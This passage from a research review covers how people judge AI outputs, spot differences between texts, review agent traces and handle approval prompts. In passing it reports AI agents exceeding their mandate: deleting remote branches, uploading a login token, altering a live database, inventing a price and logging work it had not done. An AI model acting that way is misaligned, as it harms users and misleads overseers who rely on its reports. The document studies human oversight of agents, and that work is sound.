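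Letting people vote that both responses are bad helps only if the later analysis separates those votes from ordinary ties. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) let users vote that two programs were both bad, but its ranking of models counts this as a tie, with half a win for each side, so two models that both fail get the same result as two that both succeed.

People also disagree about whether a pair contains anything acceptable. When the two annotators in *PairPref* judged the acceptability of candidate replies, both found no acceptable reply in 20 situations, and in another 26, only one of them found none. A "both bad" label therefore needs checking like any other judgement, and a written reason would make that easier.

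### Length, style and confidence

People in *PARIKSHA* slightly preferred the longer of two responses. When one response was 40 to 100 words longer, GPT-4 chose it in about 60% of comparisons, and people favoured length slightly more than GPT-4 did. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because very long answers in these languages often contained gibberish. After reading some examples, Watts and colleagues also had the impression that people liked friendly answers with good formatting, everyday language and examples.

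Bansal and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in length between the responses people chose and those they rejected, but they had limited responses to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words), which left little room for padding. In *PRIMEAPE*, which covers several languages, annotators favoured longer responses especially often in Hindi, so a result from one language may not hold in another.

Even a strong preference for longer answers doesn't show that length misled anyone. *PRIMEAPE* notes that length and content vary together in its data. A longer answer about the wine stain may win because it explains how to dry the carpet. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to expand an answer without adding information and see whether more people choose it. To test whether length distracts people from errors, they would also have to include the bleach error in both the short and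 long versions and compare how many people notice it.

The theory of joint and separate evaluation suggests that a side-by-side display may make style more influential, because differences in tone are easy to see. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that pairwise comparison amplified unimportant differences in tone or style for AI judges, though it also notes that separate scores can miss subtle differences. Whether pairwise comparison affects people in the same way is still an open question.

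A persuasive explanation can also make an error harder to notice. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about what should be true at some point in a program, such as "the delivery fee is never negative". They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. They were about equally confident in their judgments of correct and incorrect assertions.

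Some of the programmers also saw explanations in ordinary language. Poor explanations lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42% and made the programmers more confident. Someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right only about 47% of the time. An annotator's confidence is therefore a weak reason to give their label more weight. The developers in *Learning Code Preference* never reported low confidence, even on security, where they usually saw no difference between a safe program and a vulnerable one. The researchers removed the comments from some of the separate examples they prepared for training AI judges, partly because AI-written comments may make faulty code "sound right".

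### Running the code and checking the facts

People who judge code only by reading it can agree with each other and still be wrong about whether it works. *SCCGBench* (2026) tested AI-written code that calls web services, such as weather forecasts. When two annotators read the code and judged whether it "can run successfully", their verdicts matched the automatic test only 55% of the time, with a kappa of 0.05. They tended to trust code that looked right. They also agreed closely with each other, so a third annotator of the same kind would probably have changed little.

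The same annotators did very well with narrower questions. When they checked whether the code contacted the right server, used the right address and sent the right type of request, their combined answers agreed with the automatic test with a kappa of 0.90. The necessary information was in the code, but a general question didn't lead them to check it. But narrow questions didn't always help. The annotators agreed with each other (0.88) much more than with the automatic test (0.32) on whether the code handled errors properly.

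Running the code should reduce this dependence on appearances. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) tested the idea with people who chose among several AI suggestions. One group's editor constantly showed the values a program was computing. The other group could also run the code but had to add commands to print those values. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring items in a text, and the suggestions handled ties wrongly. All eight people with the live display found the error, compared with five of the eight without it.

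That result is encouraging, but if the display made no difference, all three failures would still fall in the group without it about one time in ten by chance. Across the tasks, people failed to judge a suggestion properly six times, all in the group without the live display. Some accepted faulty code, and others ran out of time before they could confirm that a suggestion worked. The live display also made it easier to tell similar suggestions apart. One person without it complained that the suggestions were "all almost the same thing".

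*BigCodeArena* runs the code as part of the comparison. Users see two AI-written programs and their results, can try out the finished web page or game, and can edit the code before they vote. The site shows neither program until both have finished, so that a faster model doesn't gain an advantage. Zhuo and colleagues give the example of two photo galleries whose code looked equally reasonable, though one was clearly better once both were running.

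They didn't ask a second group to vote without running the programs, so the 4,731 votes in their ranking can't show how much running the programs improved human judgement. They made that comparison only with AI judges. When the judges were given the results of running the code, 13 of the 15 agreed with the human votes more often, and GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. The human voters had also seen those results, so a judge with the same information could be expected to match them more often, whether or not the votes were right.

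A running program can also draw attention away from faults that don't show. Someone comparing two versions of the web shop would quickly notice an ugly checkout page but might never enter an order of exactly 40 euros. They also couldn't tell from the screen that a version stores passwords unsafely. Users therefore need to know what to try as well as how to run the program, and they may still have to read the code to check its security.

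Looking up a claim checks a factual answer much as running code checks a program, and both take time. Annotators in *PARIKSHA* needed about five minutes per judgement, and developers in *Learning Code Preference* averaged 7.8 minutes per pair. The developers were most confident when judging correctness, partly because they could test the programs themselves. They also judged those pairs faster, in 6.8 minutes compared with about nine for efficiency and security. A test that is easy to run can therefore save time as well as catch errors.

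## Experiments on marking the differences between texts

A diff saves code reviewers from searching two versions of a file for what changed. Two AI responses usually aren't versions of the same text, so a tool has to mark their differences another way. Researchers have tested such markings on chatbot answers, translations and AI edits to people's own writing, though they have measured speed and satisfaction more often than the detection rate.

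### Marking three short answers by hand

The tool that Gero and colleagues built for comparing many AI responses offers three kinds of marking: exact matches, unique words and groups of similar sentences. Suppose a chatbot gives three answers about the wine stain:

```
A: Blot the stain with a cloth. Then apply mild detergent.
B: Blot the stain with a cloth. Then apply diluted bleach.
C: Blot the stain with a cloth. Bleach would ruin the wool.
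```

To find exact matches, the tool finds the longest string of text that each pair of answers shares, splits it where sentences end and drops any piece shorter than three words. It ranks the remaining pieces by length and by how many answers contain them, and highlights at most twelve. A and B share "Blot the stain with a cloth. Then apply". The tool would drop "Then apply" and keep "Blot the stain with a cloth", which C also contains. It would therefore highlight the harmless advice about blotting but not the bleach.

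The unique-word marking gives each word a weight, which in its standard form is:

weight = times the word occurs in this answer × log(number of answers / number of answers containing it)

The tool ignores common words like "the" and highlights the five words with the highest weights in each answer. With natural logarithms, "diluted" has a weight of log(3/1) = 1.10 because only B uses it. "Bleach" has a weight of only log(3/2) = 0.41 because C mentions it too. These answers are so short that the tool could highlight both words. In longer answers, harmless words might outrank "bleach" because C's warning against it lowers its weight. If all three answers recommended bleach, its weight would be zero.

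The third marking, positional diction clustering, groups sentences with similar wording and a similar place in the answer. For two sentences X and Y:

text similarity = (words of X that appear in Y + words of Y that appear in X) / total words in X and Y

score = 1.5 × text similarity + position similarity

The tool groups two sentences if their score is above 1.2, provided that at least 70% of the sentences in the resulting group come from different answers. Suppose position similarity is 1 for sentences at the same relative position and 0 for sentences at opposite ends. The second sentences then score as follows:

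| Second sentences of | Text similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2 + 2) / 8 = 0.50 | 1.75 |
| B and C | (1 + 1) / 9 = 0.22 | 1.33 |
| A and C | 0 | 1.00 |

A and C share no words, but both match B, so the tool groups all three sentences. A reader would see the advice to use bleach right next to the warning against it. But this depends on the order of the sentences. If C opened with its warning, the score for B and C would fall to 0.33, and the tool would instead group the warning with the advice about blotting that opens A and B. The warning would score 1.27 with those sentences because it shares the word "the" with them and appears at the same point.

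### More differences listed, but not checked

Gero and colleagues tested these markings with 24 graduate students. In the easier task, each student chose one of nine AI-written versions of an email and edited it. The markings made no significant difference to how long this took or how willing the students were to send the result, perhaps because nine short emails are few enough to read in full.

The harder task was to list as many differences as possible between 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. Students listed significantly more differences with the new interface than with a plain list of responses. They also felt more successful and worked slightly longer (9.7 minutes compared with 8.8). Some found the plain list hard because, while scrolling to one model's responses, they forgot what they had noticed about the other's.

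The researchers counted the differences without checking whether they were real. A student who wrote that GPT-4 gave more cautious advice would have earned a point even if it hadn't. The new interface also arranged the responses in a grid, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the markings from the effect of the layout.

In eight case studies, people brought tasks from their own work. A prompt for a journalism project failed in one of 50 responses, which would have broken the web application it was meant for. For a legal question about trademarks, the sentence groups made it easy to compare adjectives that could affect the outcome, but the participant had to see the sentences in context to understand them. Exact matches were often stock phrases such as "However, it is important to note". Poems and stories varied so much that the tool found no groups.

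*AbstractExplorer* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence on shared words by using a language model to label the purpose of each phrase, such as method or finding, in over a thousand scientific abstracts. It can then line up phrases that have the same purpose but no words in common. In an eye-tracking study with 24 people, colouring, ordering and aligning the phrases worked best together. A similar tool could label each cleaning agent in the carpet answers, wherever it appeared. Readers would have to trust the labels, though. One researcher interviewed during the design of *AbstractExplorer* objected to relying on a language model to find relevant passages because, without checking, "there's no way for me to know what I have missed".

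### Highlighting differences in meaning

The experiments closest to a claim-by-claim comparison come from translation. A sentence and its translation share hardly any words, so a tool has to match them by meaning. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) uses an AI model that scores how closely two sentences agree. A program deletes matching phrases from both sentences, one pair at a time, and highlights short phrases whose removal improves the score a lot.

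In the first experiment, bilingual people looked for differences in meaning between English sentences and their French or Spanish translations. Of the 50 sentence pairs in each language, 15 contained a planted difference. In one, "the title of executive producer" had become "a senior role". Twelve people took part for each language, some with highlights and some without.

People with highlights found a larger share of the differences, and more of the differences they reported were real. Both improvements were significant in both languages, but only by a loose standard that accepts a 10% risk of a chance result. Agreement rose as well:

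| Agreement (kappa) | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| English and Spanish | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The improvement in accuracy matters more than the higher kappa. Showing everyone the same highlights could raise agreement even if the highlights were wrong.

A second experiment asked 40 people to find serious errors in English translations of Portuguese texts. Ten translations contained a small change that reversed the meaning, such as "harms" in place of "benefits". Another ten contained errors from a public test set, such as invented or untranslated passages. People who saw highlights found significantly more of the reversals, which people without highlights often overlooked entirely. Highlights did not significantly help with the other errors. People mostly noticed those anyway, but some rated them as minor.

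This is encouraging for AI responses, because readers can overlook a small difference such as a missing "not". But the experiments probably favoured the highlights. Briakou and colleagues took the error-free pairs mainly from translations that their AI model had already classified as equivalent, so false highlights may have been rarer than in ordinary use.

The study didn't report separate detection rates for faults with and without a highlight, so the effect of a missing highlight is unknown. One participant found changes that the AI had not highlighted, some complained of many false alarms, and some worried that relying on highlights could make them less aware of errors elsewhere.

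### Faster or more pleasant, but not more accurate

Highlights can also save time without making people more accurate. In *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces*, Ara, Salemi and colleagues (2024) asked 13 emergency volunteers whether tweets about a hurricane concerned transport or damaged infrastructure. Each volunteer used three interfaces. One highlighted relevant words, another gave AI-written reasons for and against, and the third pointed out confusing words and explained the context.

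| | Highlights | Reasons | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for 40 tweets | 16.6 minutes | 25.2 minutes | 23.1 minutes |
| Accuracy | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Rating for speed, from 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The volunteers were fastest with highlights but felt that the context interface saved more time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly and was low in every group, given that half of the correct answers were "yes" and guessing would have scored about 50%. The researchers had deliberately chosen tweets that other beginners had labelled wrongly. In one example, the tool strongly highlighted "Drive" as a transport word, although it was part of a street name. No group worked without help, so the experiment shows only that highlights were quicker than two kinds of explanation that people had to read.

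In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), paid online workers classified documents with highlights of varying quality. Good highlights made the workers faster on two of the three sets of documents, but bad highlights could make them less accurate.

Even good highlights don't reliably save time. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights, and others saw possible errors highlighted by one of two automatic methods. The rest saw highlights on passages that at least two of three other translators had changed. None of these highlights made people consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators given highlights were up to twice as slow on medical texts as they were later without them, but two-thirds were up to three times as fast on social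 media posts.

The highlights based on other translators' corrections were only modestly more useful than the automatic ones, so more accurate marking alone may not help much. However, each condition had only three translators per language, and their individual speeds varied widely.

People can also prefer one interface to another but work similarly in both. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) compared their new translation-evaluation tool with an older one, Appraise. Ten bilingual participants judged 540 translations, switching between the tools. They rated the new tool 8.3 out of 10 for clarity and Appraise 6.0. They averaged 124 seconds per item with the new tool and 145 with Appraise, which Zouhar and Kocmi consider similar given the variation. The participants also marked a similar number of errors with each tool.

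The annotators liked that the new tool responded faster and that its layout let them read texts in parallel. When someone points at a passage, the tool can also show roughly which parts of the original and the translation correspond. Some annotators found this distracting and were glad they could turn it off. The annotators' satisfaction is a good reason to choose the tool, but it doesn't show that they missed fewer errors.

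### Tracked changes for an AI's edits

Findings from code review should carry over best when an AI edits a person's own text, because the new version is derived from the old one. A word processor can then show the AI's edits as tracked changes, with deleted words crossed out and new ones in colour. In *TreeWriter* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, one participant using an ordinary editor wanted this kind of display and asked, "Can I use an external diff tool?"

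*Beyond the Chat* (2023) tested tracked changes in a writing tool called InkSync. In five-minute sessions, participants corrected a travel agency's sales email and added suggestions for a particular customer. Some had a chatbot that only replied in a separate panel, while others had one that also put its edits in the email as tracked changes, which they could accept or dismiss.

| Average | No AI | Chat only | Chat with tracked changes | All InkSync features |
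|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and informal phrases left | 12.9 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Suggestions added for the customer | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| "Easy to integrate", from 1 to 5 | – | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Participants found tracked changes much easier to use than advice in a separate panel. Their emails may also have been slightly better, but the differences in errors and added suggestions between the two chat versions are small enough to be due to chance. People with all the features left far fewer errors, which seems to be mainly because one feature looked for typos and informal language without being asked. People with only that feature left 7.0 errors.

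This experiment measured faults in the original email, but a reviewer of AI edits also has to catch faults the AI introduces. Tracked changes show a corrected comma and an invented opening time in the same way. InkSync therefore adds a warning to edits that contain new information and offers web searches to check it. A separate view later highlights all the AI-written text that remains in the document. The researchers checked 200 edits by hand and agreed with the tool on 97.5% of them about whether the edit added information. The five-minute sessions didn't include these features, so they don't show whether the warnings and searches help people catch invented facts.

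Highlighted changes, like warnings and searches, can help only people who stop to check. Writers in the *TreeWriter* study said highlighting helped them compare versions, but many still accepted suggestions without looking closely, even though the tool asked them to confirm each change.

One proposed remedy leaves the edit to the writer. In *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025), the AI highlights places where a change might help. Pointing at a highlight reveals a hint, often a single word. The writer has to work out the new wording, so they cannot accept a finished sentence unread. This method would be too slow for correcting fifty commas, but it might suit edits that change the meaning.

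Like code diffs, tracked changes do not draw attention to errors in unchanged text, such as a wrong date that the AI left in a letter it edited.

### Do highlights hide unmarked faults?

The main objection to highlights is that they draw attention away from the rest of the text, and some readers do use them to skip text. One student in the study by Gero and colleagues stopped reading a sentence once its colour showed that it resembled an earlier one. But another looked for text without colour, because it was probably unique.

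*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested the objection directly. Professional translators marked errors in German translations and gave each translation a score. In one version of the task, GPT-4 had already marked possible errors, which the translators could keep, change or delete. The researchers also damaged some translations and made sure the AI's marks didn't cover the damage. Each translator saw both the damaged and the intact version.

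| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the planted fault | 56% | 71% |
| Gave the damaged version a lower score | 86% | 76% |

Translators who saw the AI's highlights marked the planted fault more often, so the highlights don't seem to have stopped them from reading the rest. But they were less likely to score the damaged version lower than the intact one. One reason may be that the highlights made the intact versions look worse. Intact versions averaged 75.8 with the highlights and 79.5 without, while damaged versions averaged 52.6 either way.

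The 56% may also understate how many people noticed the fault without AI help. Some could have lowered the score without marking anything, while people already correcting the AI's marks may have been more likely to add their own.

The planted faults were also very obvious. The paper's example is "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Noticing a fault like this shows that people read the unmarked text, but not that they read it carefully enough to notice a missing "not". The objection may therefore still hold for subtle faults, where highlights would be most useful. To test this, researchers could plant the reversals that Briakou and colleagues used, highlight only half of them, and compare the detection rate for the other half with the rate among people who see no highlights.

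Translators accepted fewer of the AI's marks after a document in which it had left a planted fault unmarked. They accepted 84% in the document just before that one and 73% in the document just after. They changed about as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they didn't gradually stop checking. With AI marks, they spent an average of 52 seconds per passage, compared with 58 without them, and their scores agreed more closely.

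When the AI marked no errors in a passage, translators also marked none 88% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI misses little, but it would also happen if translators checked unmarked passages less carefully. They suggest skipping these passages, which would save almost a quarter of the cost and leave the ranking of translation systems nearly unchanged. That may be acceptable for a ranking, which averages over many passages, but someone who needs to find the faults in a particular text would miss every error that translators marked in the other 12%.

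## Evidence on reviewing agent traces and approving actions

People who supervise an agent may read its trace, approve its actions one at a time, or do both. Researchers have studied both tasks, mostly with small groups of participants and almost entirely in 2026.

### Errors in a browser agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, a research tool whose agent operates a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks and supervised it. The participants and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve price calculations wrong. The price calculations compared an aquarium's annual passes with its day tickets. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

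In the one faulty pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this, but the browser showed only two. The written part of a trace is the agent's own account of its work and can be wrong, so a reader sometimes has to check it against a screenshot.

In a second study, 12 people judged finished answers using different summaries of the trace. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so this ranking is tentative. Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

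For the final study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the original display and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new people each judged eight finished answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
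| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after recognising a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Counts derived from the paper's averages show that the detection rate was 54% with both displays. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People recognised errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but with only 13 cases with each display, this could be due to chance.

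The rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer is more worrying, although it was only just statistically significant. The researchers had prepared the list by hand, following the agent's account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick, and the researchers suspect these ticks made people more confident.

### Looking up facts in a trace

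Two newer tools produced better results on an easier kind of task. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about two traces, viewing one in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard. The questions covered topics such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. People answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI, taking an average of 90 seconds per question, and 80% correctly with the dashboard, taking 145 seconds. One low score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the gap in accuracy.

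In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's trace as a flowchart and colours failed actions red. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions, half with VibeTrace and half with an ordinary text log. They got 95 of 100 answers right with VibeTrace and 76 of 100 with the log. They were also faster with VibeTrace, taking 44 seconds per question compared with 100 with the log.

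Flowcharts did very well in the VibeTrace experiment and worst in the browser study, probably because people used them for different purposes. VibeTrace participants had to explain what the agent had done, locate an error or identify its cause, and a flowchart makes it easy to find the right step once the reader knows what to look for. Participants in the browser study had to decide whether anything was wrong at all, and a tidy flowchart can make faulty work look sound.

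With the museum tickets, for example, almost anyone who was asked which date the agent selected could find it in a good display. But in ordinary use nobody asks, and a person who thought of the question would already be close to catching the mistake.

Red marks help only with failures that the software recorded. In one participant's own project, VibeTrace showed three such failures: a search service had refused further requests, a command was too long, and the agent had called a tool it didn't have. If an agent chooses the wrong date on a ticket site, there is no error message, so that step would look like any other. These displays should save a lot of time for someone investigating a known problem, but neither experiment measured whether they help people discover one.

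### Noticing a fault that nobody announced

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Looks Fine to Me*, although their participants mainly had to check an agent's code rather than a long trace. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a planted defect in two. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

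Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of these failures came from doing nothing:

| How far participants got | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
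| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed the other two defects by different routes, one of them by reading the code.)

The biggest loss was between the first two rows. Many people ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. The supplied example might not have revealed this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Someone had to suspect a problem with refunds to try that. A tool that only counts how often people click, run or open things would have rated most of these participants as attentive.

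Overall, participants caught silent defects about as often before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would fit a visible failure making people more alert for a short time. However, the one-of-11 figure comes from six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

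Results improved more clearly between the first and second halves of the session, from 28% to 51%. Between the halves, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants may have learned from this that passing the checks proved little, or they may have become better at the tasks.

### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

An approval prompt calls for a quicker decision, because the agent waits until the person answers. Anthropic tested how well people make these decisions before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier (a second model that judges whether an action is safe) replaces most of the prompts. Anthropic designed the test and sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in the outcome.

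It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

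| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so they added little protection against its mistakes.

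Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, which is also one explanation for rising approval rates in pull-request review. But people who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 prompts may have included a higher share of testers who were careless from the start.

The test is probably better evidence about routine clicking than about how people behave when a lot is at stake. The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own files at risk, which could have made them less careful than usual, but knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful.

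Anthropic's comparison also leaves out false alarms, which its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly covers. In 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses the developers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

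The earlier article is more cautious about comparing auto mode with people. It calls auto mode a large improvement for those who had switched prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. The later test doesn't contradict this, because an average detection rate of 13.6% can include a few people who check everything.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own mode and the percentages depend on how many sessions the system flagged. For example, if it flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 in auto mode, auto mode would have the higher rate of harmful sessions,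 at 0.72 per 1,000 compared with 0.63 for manual approval.

### An experiment in which people blocked more

People stopped a much larger share of unwanted actions in an experiment from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions involving things like email, purchases and private data. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for.

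One group approved each action individually, and a model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Method | Share of unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approving each action | 60% |
| Automatic review | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 40% |

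Participants who approved each action still let through about 40% of the unrequested ones, but they did far better than Anthropic's testers. Several differences might explain this. More than a third of the actions they saw were unrequested, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, in some cases after dozens of ordinary ones. Yan's participants also had no task besides supervising, had practised on examples of each kind of action, and made only 18 decisions. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered, but 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on what people can catch.

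Automatic review doesn't always beat people by a wide margin. In Yan's experiment, the automatic reviewer, which wasn't Anthropic's classifier, blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions than people did.

The group with rules had the weakest protection, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were prompted about. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but these participants still blocked less. Setting the rules may have affected them in other ways too, so this isn't a clean test of whether people read each prompt more carefully when they see fewer.

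### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but the size of a plan could produce the same gap. Suppose people examine each step of a plan no more closely than a single command and object to 3% of the steps. If their objections to different steps are independent, the chance that they object to something in a plan with n steps is:

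1 − 0.97ⁿ

For a plan with 16 steps, this comes to 39%.

A plan also makes it easier to notice the kinds of mistakes that developers most often want to correct. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, while only 34% mentioned a risky command. If the agent plans to change the delivery threshold for the wrong country, the web shop's developer can see that from one sentence of the plan, but the individual commands might be a file search, an edit and a test run that all look normal.

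Rejecting a plan may also mean something different from rejecting a command. Someone who rejects a plan is often asking for a better version, and the agent hasn't yet done any work that would be lost. Rejecting a command interrupts a task in progress, and the person may not know a better command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems let users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Without that distinction, a 39% rejection rate could mostly reflect differences of taste.

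The approval rate for commands is even less informative about detection. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people also refuse 3% of the harmless ones, for instance because they prefer a different tool. They would approve 96.90% of all commands if they caught every dangerous one and 96.99% if they caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as in Anthropic's test, so the approval rate would round to 97% in both cases.

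The 97% approval rate is also incomplete because it covers only commands that led to a prompt, and many run without one. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Reviewing a plan can't replace reviewing actions, because the agent makes further decisions along the way. In the aquarium task, the agent made up the youth price, though a plan to "look up the ticket prices and compare them" would have been good. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. In interviews with 17 developers, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that setting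 limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result were separate activities. Each can catch different faults.

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. An experiment that planted the same fault in a plan, a single command and the final result would show where people are most likely to notice it.

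### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the survey provides little evidence that developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully. However, the groups were too small to rule out a moderate link.

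Developers can reasonably approve some actions without close review, such as web searches by an agent that has no access to anything private. Respondents' answers varied with risk, though less than one might hope. About 36% often approved access to the internet or connected tools without close review, and 21% often did so for reading passwords or other sensitive files.

Developers who knew about the dangers of agents weren't more cautious. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long each person had used agents.

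Developers who inspected diffs were an exception. They were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and reads of sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Another possible explanation is that people who open diffs also read prompts more carefully.

The survey by Salerno and colleagues found a similar mix of habits. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About 77% said they pay more attention when the agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. One interviewee recalled an agent asking to delete the computer's entire C drive, which is hard to overlook. But people who skim have to notice that a command deletes something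 before they know to read it more carefully, and the way a prompt displays the command may make that difficult.

### One deletion shown in three ways

A code diff covers only the project's files, so it leaves out changes to a database or another folder, and actions that change nothing, such as reading a password and sending it to someone. Reviewing the diff would not have revealed the internal incidents that Anthropic describes. One agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) on a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database.

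Suppose the web shop's developer asks an agent to remove old build files, which the computer generates from the program and can generate again. The shop's product photos are in a folder next to the project. As command text, the request looks like this:

```
Remove old build files
rm -rf build ../photos
```

The command `rm -rf` deletes folders and everything in them without further confirmation, and the two dots refer to the folder that contains the project. To object, the developer has to notice the second folder name, know what the dots mean and remember what the photos are for. The description above the command makes an objection less likely, because it mentions only the build files.

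A preview of effects would list what the command is about to do:

```
Permanently delete 2,052 files
    212  in the project       shop/build
  1,840  OUTSIDE the project  photos
```

For a simple deletion, a tool can produce this by finding the matching files without removing them. Doing so is harder for commands like `npm test`, because the tool would have to work out what the project's script does.

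With a before-and-after view, the tool doesn't need to understand the command. It runs the command on a copy of the folders and compares the results:

```
Folder        Before         After
shop/build    212 files      deleted
shop/source   96 files       96 files
photos        1,840 files    deleted
```

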